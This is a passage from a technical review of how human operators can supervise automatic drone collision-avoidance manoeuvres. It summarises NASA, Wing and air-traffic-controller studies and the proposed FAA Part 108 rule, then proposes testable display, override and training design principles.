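| Response to early alerts | 15.7 s | 19.9 s | 19.2 s |
| Response to urgent warnings | 8.6 s | 10.1 s | 11.2 s |
| Time before the pilot sent the aircraft back to its route | 46 s | 60 s | 70 s |
| Unnecessary circling after a task was complete | 16 s | 76 s | 214 s |
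| Tasks completed | 2.9 | 9.3 | 12.7 |

Three losses in 265 conflicts are too few to establish a trend. Only one resulted from a slow response. In the other two, pilots turned back towards their route too soon, as some had done in NASA's tests with a single aircraft.

Supervising more aircraft barely slowed the pilots as long as conflicts came one at a time. They responded in 12 to 13 seconds if the threatened aircraft was already on the map, and in 14 to 16 seconds if they had to switch to it. The delay became serious when two aircraft had conflicts at once. Pilots usually dealt with the aircraft on the map first, after about 17 seconds, and took 28 to 30 seconds to respond to the other conflict.

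Yellow bands meant that the aircraft would lose well clear in 25 to 55 seconds, and red bands meant less than 25. A pilot who responded 30 seconds after an early alert began was responding at about the time it became urgent. Some pilots noticed the second conflict only when the urgent warning sounded. NASA did not test three conflicts at once, but if the pilot had taken another 12 seconds to respond to a third, only about 15 seconds would have remained before the aircraft lost well clear.

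The pilots' other work suffered more than their separation from traffic. With five aircraft, they left each one circling more than three and a half minutes longer than necessary. They also forgot to send aircraft back to their routes after a conflict, because they had switched to another aircraft and no sound marked the end of the conflict.

Monk and colleagues conclude that adding aircraft drastically reduced efficiency but still increased the total work done. The second and third aircraft each added about 3.2 completed tasks, and the fourth and fifth each added about 1.7.

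In interviews, pilots said three aircraft was about the most they could comfortably manage alone. They wanted the map to switch automatically to an aircraft with a conflict, more distinct sounds for simultaneous conflicts, and a recommended manoeuvre already filled in for severe encounters. About 70% would have accepted automatic avoidance of threats that required immediate action. Monk and colleagues also suggest an automatic return to course, which would have shortened the detours that pilots forgot to end.

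The simulation left out some of the hardest combinations of tasks. No conflicts occurred during the camera searches, and each run with several aircraft included only one event in which two aircraft had conflicts at once.

### Wing's pilots and their simulated fleets

A comfortable limit of three aircraft is hard to reconcile with one person overseeing a hundred delivery drones. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) at Oregon State University argue that the link between larger fleets and poor performance comes from research on ground robots in the early 2010s and does not hold for highly automated drones. They tested this with Wing's pilots in Wing's delivery simulator.

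The results cover six pilots, all men aged 28 to 45. A seventh took part, but the simulator had the wrong settings for that pilot. In the first hour, each pilot supervised about 30 drones in the air at once, flying from either 10 or 24 launch sites. In the second hour, the drones flew from 24 sites, and the average number in the air rose to about 76, with a maximum of 96. In each hour, a crewed aircraft came near the drones, then two more did so at overlapping times, and finally the weather became bad enough to require a halt.

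The drones received delivery orders, flew and landed automatically. The pilot watched for crewed aircraft and bad weather, and decided whether to pause the system. Pausing stops new departures but lets drones already in flight complete their deliveries. Wing's pilots can also order drones to land immediately, but the researchers left this option out.

They estimated workload from heart rate, breathing, eye movements, voice and muscle activity, on a scale where 60 or more counts as overload. They also asked the pilots to rate their own workload and answer questions about the situation. Separately, they predicted workload with the modelling tool IMPRINT Pro.

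| | About 30 drones, 10 sites | About 30 drones, 24 sites | About 76 drones, 24 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured: workload from sensors | 28.5 | 29.4 | 29.2 |
| Measured: pilots' own ratings, rescaled to 100 | 24.0 | 20.8 | 18.4 |
| Measured: correct answers about the situation | 92.6% | 92.6% | 96.3% |
| Modelled: predicted workload | 77.8 | 77.8 | 91.8 |

The measurements show no harm from a larger fleet, but every pilot supervised the larger fleet second, on the same day, so an hour of practice could have hidden an increase in workload. Six pilots are also too few to rule out a modest effect. The report's claim to "debunk the traditional theory" therefore goes too far.

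The high scores on the questions are less impressive because the questions were often easy to answer correctly. Two of the three asked whether the pilot expected the system's status or operability to change soon, and the right answer was nearly always no. The third asked for the most erratic aircraft, and any aircraft on the display counted as correct if no planned encounter was under way.

The weather change was a harder test. In the first hour, four of the six pilots had not reacted about two minutes after a report of high winds appeared on the screen, and three of them still had not after more than five and a half minutes. Seven of the 12 answers about what would happen next were therefore wrong, although the pilots' workload was normal. They did much better in the second hour, when they knew what to look for. Low workload doesn't guarantee that a supervisor will notice an important change.

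The model's predictions come from an assumption about how people scan a display. The workload of watching n drones is

w = a(1 + r ln n)

where a is the workload of watching one drone and r, which the researchers set to 0.5, controls how fast workload grows. Going from 30 drones to 76 raises w by 17%, whereas a model that added the same workload for every drone would multiply it by 2.5. Even so, the model predicted overload in all conditions, at roughly three times the measured level. Adams and colleagues blame the limits of the tool and the lack of accurate models for this kind of work. The formula is therefore weak evidence for any particular limit on fleet size, high or low.

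The study also doesn't cover how pilots supervise avoidance manoeuvres. The researchers placed the crewed aircraft so that pilots would need to watch them but would not need to pause the system, and pilots did not have to judge whether a drone had turned the right way.

Wing has an interest in the result, since evidence that fleet size doesn't matter would support its case for larger fleets. It supplied the simulator, the pilots and the site, and its staff triggered the simulated traffic. NASA funded the study, according to Oregon State University's *Aiming for Safer Skies through UAS research*. A second phase should be a tougher test, because it is meant to vary conditions that the researchers expect to affect performance, such as the size and geography of the service area.

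Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* describes an earlier study led by Adams, in which one person supervised more than 100 ground and aerial robots. *GURU* adds that the person's measured workload repeatedly crossed the overload threshold. Wing's pilots supervised nearly as many aircraft without coming close to that threshold. Most likely, fleet size affects workload mainly by changing how often the aircraft need the person. This would also explain why NASA's pilots, who had to fly every manoeuvre and time every task, felt stretched by five aircraft.

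### Automatic avoidance with several operators

In *Uncrewed Aerial System Traffic Management Beyond Visual Line of Sight Multi Operator*, Petty and Ghatas describe a more recent NASA simulation in which small drones avoided one another automatically. Five operators in two control rooms each supervised one eight-rotor drone at 150 to 250 ft, so the study measured how operators share airspace, not how one person manages a fleet.

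Before take-off, a traffic-management service checked each flight plan against the others. In flight, NASA's onboard software ICAROUS avoided traffic, mostly by making the drone climb or descend while it kept to its route. In one of the five scenarios, a drone had to divert to an emergency landing site and crossed another drone's route. In another, a drone had to return home immediately. The last scenario combined these two emergencies. One emergency could set off avoidance manoeuvres on several aircraft, which is another reason to expect alerts in clusters.

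The operators rated their mental demand at about 4 out of 10 in all five scenarios, and the emergencies hardly changed it. Petty and Ghatas call the results exploratory. The scenarios ran in the same order every day, and researchers sometimes stood in for absent participants. The operators were NASA staff who knew the software and had no other task.

The ten participants' comments are more useful than their ratings. They found ICAROUS helpful, but they wanted to know which aircraft it was avoiding, what path it intended to take and how it made its decisions. Each participant had only one drone, and an operator with fifty would have even less chance of working these things out from the movement of the symbols.

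More messages would not necessarily help. Warnings from the traffic-management service got in the way of the drone's controls, so operators dismissed them quickly, with little time to read them. An operator could deactivate ICAROUS at any time but could not reactivate it, so one hasty decision would leave the drone without automatic avoidance.

### The proposed US rule

In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules for routine BVLOS flights. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that US law gave the agency until 7 December 2026 to issue the final version, and that the White House's regulatory office had been reviewing it since 10 July. The review was still under way on 3 December, so the details below come from the proposal.

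The FAA would require an operating certificate for flights that are riskier because of the aircraft's size, weight or speed, or the size of the fleet. According to the FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS*, certified companies would need an operations supervisor, responsible for overall safety and security, and a flight coordinator. Pilot Institute, a training company, writes in its summary *part 108 explained* that the coordinator would have "tactical oversight" of the aircraft and could monitor several at once. If anyone saw an avoidance manoeuvre, it would be the coordinator. The phrase "tactical oversight" alone does not specify whether the coordinator must be able to stop a manoeuvre or only to stop further flights.

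DroneXL's *new faa drone rules part 108 explained* (2025) quotes the FAA's reasoning that the pilot's role has shrunk and will keep shrinking as the industry relies on technology instead of human intervention. This is a fair description of Wing's system, but it doesn't show that the technology will handle the rare cases in which a person used to intervene.

DroneUp, a drone company, opposes dropping the remote pilot. It argues that a vague title such as "flight coordinator" weakens accountability, and it wants more comprehensive training for the role. Training would help with procedures, but it would not give a coordinator more time to assess a manoeuvre.

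The proposal would also change who has to give way. Drones would have to yield to all crewed aircraft that broadcast their position and to those "operating in specific locations", according to *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes*, from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA). Ray (2026) lists the locations in *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule*.

| Crewed aircraft | Who would have to yield |
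|---|---|
| Broadcasts its position by ADS-B or another approved device | The drone |
| Does not broadcast, in Class B or C airspace around busy airports | The drone |
| Does not broadcast, taking off or landing at an airport or heliport | The drone |
| Does not broadcast, over the most densely populated areas | The drone |
| Does not broadcast, anywhere else | The crewed aircraft |

Under the last row, a paramotor pilot over farmland who broadcasts nothing would have to give way to a delivery drone, reversing the usual duty. The pilot would first have to see the drone. If it has one-fiftieth of the visible area of a light aircraft, then by the earlier visual-search formula the pilot would have to be about seven times closer to spot it at the same rate, ignoring haze.

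The change would make it harder for the coordinator to tell why a drone has not manoeuvred. A drone that holds its course near an ultralight might have the right of way, or it might have failed to detect the ultralight. The collision risk is the same in either case, so the coordinator could not ignore the encounter just because the drone had the right of way.

More than half of the original comments on the proposal concerned right of way, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*. The FAA accepted further comments until 11 February 2026, including comments on cheaper or portable devices that could make crewed aircraft electronically visible and alert their pilots. AVweb also reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between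 crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

In Europe, Regulation (EU) 2021/666 already requires crewed aircraft to make themselves electronically visible in designated U-space airspace if they are not receiving an air traffic control service. The European drone regulation, 2019/947, keeps the role of remote pilot and defines an autonomous operation as one in which that pilot cannot intervene. A flight is therefore not legally autonomous as long as someone could intervene, even if that person is watching so many other drones that the ability to intervene is no longer of practical use.

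### What supervision can mean at this scale

An operator with a hundred drones cannot judge each avoidance manoeuvre in the seconds available, so most of the useful decisions have to come before or after the manoeuvre. Before the flights, a person can approve where the drones may go, how far they may leave their routes and what conditions should stop them. In the simulator, Wing's pilots followed a limit of this kind and had to pause deliveries if a crewed aircraft was below a set height and was inside or heading for an inner circle on the traffic display.

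During the flights, the operator can suspend operations. This suits problems that last for minutes, such as high winds or a helicopter searching the area. How much a late decision costs depends on how quickly new drones take off. In steady operation,

departures per minute = drones in the air / average flight time in minutes

If each flight lasts ten minutes, keeping 30 drones in the air takes three takeoffs a minute. A pilot who misses a weather report for five minutes and 40 seconds, as three of Wing's pilots did, would let another 17 drones take off in that time. With 76 drones in the air, 43 more would take off.

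A pause does not help the drones already flying. Ordering them all to land at once is quicker but could create new conflicts, since a drone that diverts may cross the routes of others, as happened in NASA's simulated emergencies. Monk and colleagues also suggest letting an operator hand aircraft over to another operator when something unusual happens. This could help with a problem that lasts several minutes, but it is unlikely to help when an intruder is ten seconds away.

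Someone can review what the drones did after the flights, but this takes time. If the fleet of 100 in the earlier example manoeuvred at every alert, it would make 80 manoeuvres in an eight-hour shift, and checking them at three minutes each would take four hours. However, a fleet usually shares the same software, so a defect that a reviewer finds in one drone's log probably affects all of them, and the company can suspend flights until it is fixed.

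This works only if the review is prompt. If 1% of the manoeuvres in this fleet were unsafe, one would occur about every ten hours of operation. A company that flew 12 hours a day would have about eight unsafe manoeuvres between reviews if it checked its logs once a week, and about one if it checked them every evening.

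## Design principles for manoeuvres a person can supervise

Airline pilots have also had trouble supervising automatic flight. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) draws on surveys, incident reports and simulator studies of airliner crews. Pilots describing incidents asked what the autopilot was doing, what it would do next, why it had done something and how to make it stop.

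Woods and Sarter call these episodes automation surprises. They are most likely when the automation acts without an instruction immediately beforehand, the crew does not fully understand how it works, and feedback about its present and future behaviour is weak. An automatic avoidance manoeuvre always starts without an instruction, so designers can reduce surprises only by improving the operator's understanding and the feedback.

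Crews mostly discovered the problem from the aircraft's movements rather than their displays, for example when an airliner flew through its target altitude without levelling off. An operator whose drone is ten seconds from a helicopter can't safely rely on finding out that way. *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century* (Dekker, 2019) still described such surprises as a significant safety concern two decades later.

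The table turns these concerns into rules that a designer could test. The thresholds are suggested starting points, not limits from a standard.

| Rule | Possible test | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Show the whole manoeuvre and how it ends | Freeze the display two seconds after an alert: nine in ten operators can draw the rest of the path | Experiments on large aircraft |
| Make the return to course as predictable as the avoidance | Operators know when the return will start and in which direction; no simulated return causes a new conflict | Experiments on large aircraft and helicopters |
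| Limit changes of command | Report reversals per 100 encounters next to the risk ratio | Experiments for the effect on pilots, judgement for the limit |
| Keep the manoeuvre inside a volume approved beforehand | No simulated manoeuvre leaves the volume in the strongest permitted wind | Judgement |
| State the triggering traffic and the reason | Operators can point to the intruder within two seconds | Judgement, with mixed experiments on explanations |
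| Show who has control | Operators notice a scripted failure within three seconds | One experiment with five pilots |
| Make override one action with a defined consequence | Operators can say what the aircraft will do after an override | Experiment for the single action, judgement for the consequence |
| Train on sound manoeuvres that look wrong | Trained operators let more sound manoeuvres finish and stop as many unsafe ones as before | Judgement |
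| Record events for replay | A reviewer can rebuild what the operator saw, second by second | Judgement and airline practice |
| Validate with people as well as pilot models | The delays and errors in the model match those of real operators | Experiments |

### The path and its end

Showing the whole manoeuvre addresses the weak feedback. Most of the remote pilots in the Dutch and Swedish video study preferred complete routes, although the complete routes they saw were also better routes. A display should draw the path from the aircraft's current position to the point where it rejoins its route, and show the expected passing distance.

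A display can easily show the complete path of a manoeuvre when the software fixes its shape in advance, as Amazon's does. ACAS sXu chooses a new command every second, so it has no complete path to draw. A designer could simulate its future commands, assuming the intruder holds its course, and draw the resulting path as a dashed line. The line would jump whenever the intruder turned, so tests of the display should include turning intruders and check whether operators notice the change.

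The same principles should apply to the automatic return, because helicopter pilots took over from it more often than from the avoidance manoeuvre. Katz and colleagues list automatic return as ongoing work and say that it must not create new conflicts. The software should therefore check the whole return path for conflicts before starting, turn in the shorter direction and announce the return a fixed time beforehand.

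These checks can keep the aircraft off its route for longer. An aircraft flying at 120 knots at right angles to its route gets about 310 m further away for every five seconds it waits. A drone flying parallel to its route inside a tube gets almost no further away while it waits, which is a good argument for that shape of manoeuvre.

### Should the aircraft do what the operator would do?

A manoeuvre is easier to predict if it's the one the operator would have flown. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) reports a test of a similar idea with air traffic controllers. Strategic conformance is how closely a decision aid appears to match its user's way of solving problems. Westin, Borst and Hilburn replayed the controllers' own solutions because software might have imitated each controller badly.

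In the first week, 16 experienced controllers resolved conflicts by hand in a simulator. The researchers then prepared advice for each controller. Half of it repeated the controller's own solution to a conflict, and half came from a colleague who had solved the same conflict differently. In the final week, the controllers saw disguised versions of the same traffic and had 15 seconds to accept or reject advice they believed came from automation.

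Participants accepted 75.0% of their own 256 solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues' 256. They took 4.9 seconds on average to respond to their own and 5.9 seconds to respond to their colleagues'. But they rejected a quarter of their own solutions, and they said afterwards that they had not recognised any as their own.

The amount of traffic affected acceptance almost as much. Controllers accepted 57.0% of advice in light traffic and 74.6% in heavy traffic, perhaps because time pressure kept them from evaluating it fully. This makes acceptance a poor measure of supervision. The researchers also told the controllers that the advice would always resolve the conflict, so the study could not test whether they would catch unsafe advice.

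Westin, Borst and Hilburn's 2015 follow-up, *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, looked for reasons why controllers rejected their own solutions. Fourteen Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees, solved the same conflict four times. Ten were consistent by at least one of four measures, but only three always turned the same aircraft to the right. In his thesis, Westin concludes that controllers were consistent about whether one aircraft should pass in front of or behind the other, but not about the direction or size of the turn. It may therefore be more useful for a display to show "passing behind" than "heading 120".

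The follow-up also found that the supposed source of the advice and a display with more information about the traffic made little difference in the simulations. But in questionnaires, controllers were more favourable towards a human adviser and thought the richer display made the advice easier to understand.

None of this makes a strong case for tailoring each drone to its operator. Operators change shifts, and a drone that avoided the same helicopter differently after a handover would be harder to supervise. Westin thinks uniform behaviour may suit cockpits better than personalised behaviour. He also warns that users can come to trust a system that matches their style regardless of how well it performs.

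A more modest rule would use operators' expectations as a tie-breaker. If two directions have nearly the same estimated risk, the software could choose the one most operators expect, and make the same choice for every operator. Designers should simulate the encounters with and without the tie-breaker to measure how much risk it adds.

### Explanations that fit the time available

An explanation might help when the manoeuvre differs from what the operator expected. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (Westin, Borst and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 34 air traffic controllers in Italy and Sweden, 32 of whom provided usable data. The advice followed the individual controller's preferences, the group's preferences or an optimised policy. Reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, produced the optimised policy. This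 policy set how early an existing avoidance algorithm should act and how much separation it should leave.

The controllers saw the advice in three forms. The simplest showed only a line for the new heading. The second added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would cause a conflict. The third also included a text explanation with the separation the advice was meant to achieve.

More explanation had no significant overall effect, though the data leaned towards a negative one. Matching the advice to the controller's preferences gave inconsistent results. Controllers in one Italian scenario agreed more with the optimised advice than with advice from their personal model, while those in one Swedish scenario preferred the personal and group models. Each personal model was built from only six examples. The optimised advice was designed to give roughly 7 nautical miles of separation in Italy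 and 10.5 in Sweden.

The most useful result comes from an Italian scenario with the fullest explanation. Controllers whose usual separation was close to the software's optimised one left the optimised separation unchanged (a median change of zero), while the others changed it by a median of 2.57 nautical miles. The explanation seems to have made disagreement with the software easier to see, which a supervisor needs, even though it lowers acceptance.

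Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, turned the results into design guidelines. They conclude that explanation is unnecessary as long as the system does the right thing, but this doesn't help an operator who has to judge whether it is doing the right thing. Their advice for urgent situations is more practical. They recommend showing only the separation the manoeuvre should achieve and leaving further detail for when there is time.

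NASA's work on alerts supports matching information to urgency. *SC-228 Inclusion of DAA Warning Alert for TCAS Interoperability* (Fern, 2016) compared two simulations for large uncrewed aircraft. In one, a single alert covered the whole period from about 75 seconds before the loss of well clear. The other raised a separate warning when 25 seconds or less remained. Pilots sent their first command 7.7 to 10.4 seconds after a warning, depending on the display, and 9.9 to 16.3 seconds after the single alert. The displays also differed between the simulations, so the warning level may not explain the whole difference.

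One display let pilots test a manoeuvre before flying it. After an early alert, pilots using it took 20.7 seconds to make their first input, compared with 9.6 seconds on the fastest display. After a warning, the difference was only about a second, apparently because pilots skipped the tool when they knew they were short of time. A small drone's display should probably hide such a tool when time is short and hold back the details until after the manoeuvre.

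For a table-based system such as ACAS sXu, a useful explanation would also compare the chosen manoeuvre with the best rejected option, for example "Climbing because a descent would pass closer". The stored values alone can't provide this comparison because they combine collision risk with the penalties for alerts and reversals, so the designer would have to estimate the passing distances separately.

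Designers can check whether an explanation is true by editing a recorded encounter and rerunning it. If the display showed a helicopter as the reason for a climb, the drone should no longer climb once the helicopter is removed from the data. If it still climbs, the explanation is wrong.

### Steady commands and late corrections

Pilots follow fewer commands when the commands keep changing, and the A* planner's stable routes were more popular than bands that appeared and disappeared. Designers therefore have good reason to make ACAS-style software less likely to reverse its commands, although a reversal may be needed if the intruder has changed direction.

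Suppose the software assigns a penalty N to a near mid-air collision (NMAC) and a penalty c to a reversal. In a simplified form, it reverses when

N (p₁ − p₂) > c

where p₁ is the risk of an NMAC if the aircraft continues and p₂ the risk if it reverses. The table follows an intruder that has just started to climb towards the aircraft, with N = 10,000 and invented risks.

| Time since the intruder changed course | Risk if the aircraft continues | Risk if it reverses now | Benefit of reversing | With c = 100 | With c = 500 |
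|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2% | 2% | 0 | Continue | Continue |
| 1 s | 4% | 2.5% | 150 | Reverse | Continue |
| 2 s | 7% | 3.5% | 350 | Already reversed | Continue |
| 3 s | 12% | 5% | 700 | Already reversed | Reverse |

The higher penalty delays the correction by two seconds and doubles the remaining risk, from 2.5% to 5%.

But the apparent climb after one second might be an error in the altitude data. Suppose that in such cases the low-penalty system reverses needlessly and then reverses back, which leaves a risk of 1.5%, while the high-penalty system never moves and has a risk of 0.5%. If a share s of the apparent climbs are real, the low penalty is safer when

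2.5 s > 1.0 (1 − s), or s > 29%

A heavier penalty on reversing a manoeuvre makes a collision avoidance system steadier. When sensors are noisy, this can make the system safer as well as easier to supervise. The same penalty may lead to deaths if the sensors are good, so designers shouldn't copy one from an aircraft with different sensors.

A penalty for changing a command is better than a fixed waiting time because it allows a reversal as soon as the benefit is large enough. With a five-second wait, the aircraft in the example would still be flying towards the intruder when the risk of continuing reached 12%.

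Katz and colleagues report that tuning ACAS X took 15 months. Engineers repeatedly simulated encounters, measured the results and adjusted the logic by hand or with an automated optimiser. Besides collision risk, engineers measure how often a collision avoidance system alerts unnecessarily, reverses a command or sends an aircraft through the other's altitude. Katz and colleagues consider it critical to pilots' trust that reversals and crossings are rare. They describe the trade-off between safety and steadiness but don't give the penalties or the risk at each setting, so other designers can't use ACAS X to decide how much safety to give up for a steadier system.

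Designers could publish a curve of risk ratio against reversals per 100 encounters, with one point for each penalty they tried. Smoothing the display to hide reversals would not solve the problem, because the operator would then see the aircraft make a manoeuvre that contradicts the stated plan.

### A volume with firm edges

If the operator approves in advance the volume of airspace a drone may use, they can recognise an unsafe manoeuvre without judging the traffic, because any movement outside that volume is wrong. Approving the volume also gives the operator a real task. The FAA's human factors design standard requires an active role for users at every level of automation, on the grounds that nobody can stay aware by watching passively. Nobody appears to have tested whether operators supervise better with an approved volume, so this principle rests on judgement.

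Control barrier functions are one way to enforce the edges. Let h be the drone's distance from the nearest edge. The software permits only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −k h

and, among those, selects the one closest to the command the drone would otherwise follow. With k = 0.5 per second, a drone 20 m from the edge may approach it at up to 10 m/s, and a drone 4 m away at up to 2 m/s. It slows as it approaches and, if it can follow these commands exactly, never crosses.

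The method can fail to find a command that satisfies every limit. In *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues used it in 2024 to keep a simulated surveillance aircraft away from hostile ships. When there were many ships, the method sometimes failed in this way, and the aircraft flew on into danger without a warning. Some of the 28 participants, none of whom were pilots, did not step in.

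A drone caught between an intruder and the edge of its volume could have the same problem. The designer has to decide beforehand which limit the drone will break, and the display has to show the operator which one it is. A small volume also makes avoidance harder, as Amazon's results with a flatter tube showed.

### Control and override

The surveillance study also shows why a display should make clear whether the automation is working. Under a high workload, 44.4% of participants correctly answered a question about the situation when the automation avoided the ships, compared with 70.3% when they did so themselves. The questions differed between the conditions, so the gap may partly reflect a harder question and is weaker evidence than the undetected failures.

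The display should compare the commanded movement with the measured one and raise an alarm if they differ, because an "AUTO" label may stay on after the aircraft has stopped following commands. This comparison will cause some false alarms in gusty wind, and the designer can measure how many.

The five pilots in NASA's test of silent failures complained about having to disengage the automation before entering a command. One action should be enough to override it. Deciding what the aircraft does next is harder, since "stop avoiding" could mean holding the present height, returning to the route, hovering or landing. The operator has no time to choose from a menu, so the designer has to pick one response and teach it to operators.

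Each override should also include the number of the command the operator saw. If the aircraft has since reversed its manoeuvre, it can reject the outdated override and report this, so that the operator does not accidentally cancel the new manoeuvre. The drawback is that an operator who does want to cancel it has to press again. The operator should also be able to switch automatic avoidance back on with one action, which the software in NASA's multi-operator simulation did not allow.

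Cocchioni and colleagues argue that people responsible for safety need the authority to change what the system does, even if their changes are sometimes slightly worse. That is reasonable for controllers, who have minutes to act. When a drone is a few seconds from an intruder, a designer can give the operator little authority during the manoeuvre, but can provide it in advance through the approved volume and the conditions for flight.

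In the 2017 conformance study, some advice required the controller's approval, and some took effect after 15 seconds unless the controller rejected it. Westin found no difference between the two, but controllers usually answered within six seconds, so the timeout seldom mattered. Designers shouldn't take this as evidence that approval and veto are interchangeable when a link is slow or the operator is looking elsewhere.

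### Training, replay and trials with people

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that people who monitor automation need skill, because unskilled people wouldn't know what to look for, and *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates her point. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that they relied on recipes more than they liked and wanted pilots to have more chances to explore how the automation worked. One said the most important lesson was knowing when to switch it off.

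Operators also need to learn when to leave automatic collision avoidance on. Training could pair manoeuvres that look alike but have different causes, such as a turn towards an intruder to pass behind it and the same turn caused by a bearing error. Sound and unsafe manoeuvres should be scored separately, because an operator who never overrides anything will get every sound one right. Operators should also learn how rare unsafe manoeuvres are in service, since a course in which half the examples are unsafe could make them too ready to intervene.

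Replay for drones could follow the practice for airliners. TCAS and ACAS X broadcast information about every resolution advisory (RA), which airlines, regulators and researchers collect. According to Katz and colleagues, this monitoring helped the ACAS X developers greatly reduce undesired alerts. Small drones that follow DO-396 may not use a transponder or broadcast by ADS-B, so their companies would have to supply the logs. A log should include the sensor tracks, each command and the best alternative, the software version, and what was on the operator's screen at each moment. Without a record of the screen, a reviewer could blame an operator for ignoring a command that arrived late.

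Engineers who simulate the pilot should base the simulated delays, missed alerts and refusals on measured pilot behaviour, then check them again when the display changes. ACAS Xa's developers flew 279 scripted encounters in two major flight tests of the system, which is the airliner version of ACAS X. Airline pilots then used it in ordinary service for nine months, which showed that its traffic alerts and tracking needed changes.

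For small drones, even a simple trial needs a fair number of people. If none of 60 independent operators misjudges a manoeuvre, the true error rate is probably below about 5% (3 divided by 60, a standard approximation for a 95% limit). Ten trials from each of six operators are weaker evidence, because one person's answers tend to be similar.

### One encounter redesigned

In the earlier example, a drone flies north at 20 m/s and another aircraft crosses from its left at 50 m/s, 20 m below it. The drone climbs 30 m to the edge of its approved tube. Suppose the other aircraft is a helicopter, the alert comes ten seconds before the closest point of approach (CPA), and the drone climbs at a steady 5 m/s. Data take 1.5 seconds to reach the operator, and commands take one second to reach the drone.

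The redesigned display adds a side view, because the climb would not show on an ordinary map.

| Time after alert | What the aircraft do | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The drone starts to climb, with the helicopter 550 m away | No change yet |
| 1.5 s | The drone is 7.5 m above its route and the helicopter 470 m away | Helicopter highlighted, whole path in the side view, and "Aircraft from left. Climbing 30 m to pass above" |
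| 6 s | The drone levels off at the edge of the tube | Measured height close to the planned line |
| 10 s | They pass 119 m apart | Passing distance |
| 15 s | The drone stays at the edge | "Returning to route in 5 s" and a short tone |
| 20 s | The drone starts to descend | Path back to the route |
| 26 s | The drone is back on its route | "Route resumed" and a link to the replay |

The countdown runs on the drone, and the display corrects it for the link delay. Details of the rejected alternatives appear only in the replay.

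The override is a single button labelled "Hold height". If the operator presses it four seconds after the alert, the drone receives the command at five seconds and levels off 25 m above its route. It then passes 45 m above the helicopter, which is more than 100 ft, so there is no near mid-air collision (NMAC). If the button instead sent the drone straight back to its route, it would pass only 20 m above the helicopter, causing an NMAC. The operator makes the same decision in both designs, but the designer's choice of what the button does makes the second much more dangerous.

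If the drone does not climb, the redesigned system detects this after two seconds, when the drone should have climbed 10 m. The alarm appears 1.5 seconds later with a climb command already filled in. An operator who responds in 2.9 seconds, the average for pre-filled commands in NASA's simulation, gets the command to the drone 7.4 seconds after the alert. The drone can then climb 13 m before the CPA, to 33 m (108 ft) above the helicopter. But the helicopter comes within 500 ft horizontally two seconds before the CPA, when the drone has climbed only 3 m and is about 75 ft above it, so an NMAC still occurs. A backup on the drone should therefore try to start a climb without waiting for the operator.

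The hardest case for this design is a helicopter that starts to climb at 5 m/s just as the alert comes. It reaches the drone's new height at the CPA, where the two are 108 m apart. If the drone reverses three seconds after the alert, it passes 50 m below the helicopter. If it reverses after six seconds, it passes 20 m below, so each second of delay reduces the vertical separation by 10 m. An operator could not diagnose this and send a correction in time. The software would have to reverse on its own, which Amazon's one-time choice does not allow, and the display would have to show "Aircraft climbing. Now descending to pass below".

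A trial could compare this display with an ordinary map and include all of these cases, along with a false track. Two seconds after the alert, operators should predict the drone's path, then decide whether to override. The trial should count both the sound climbs they stop and the failures they miss. Otherwise, a display that reduced overrides by making operators more trusting could look like an improvement.
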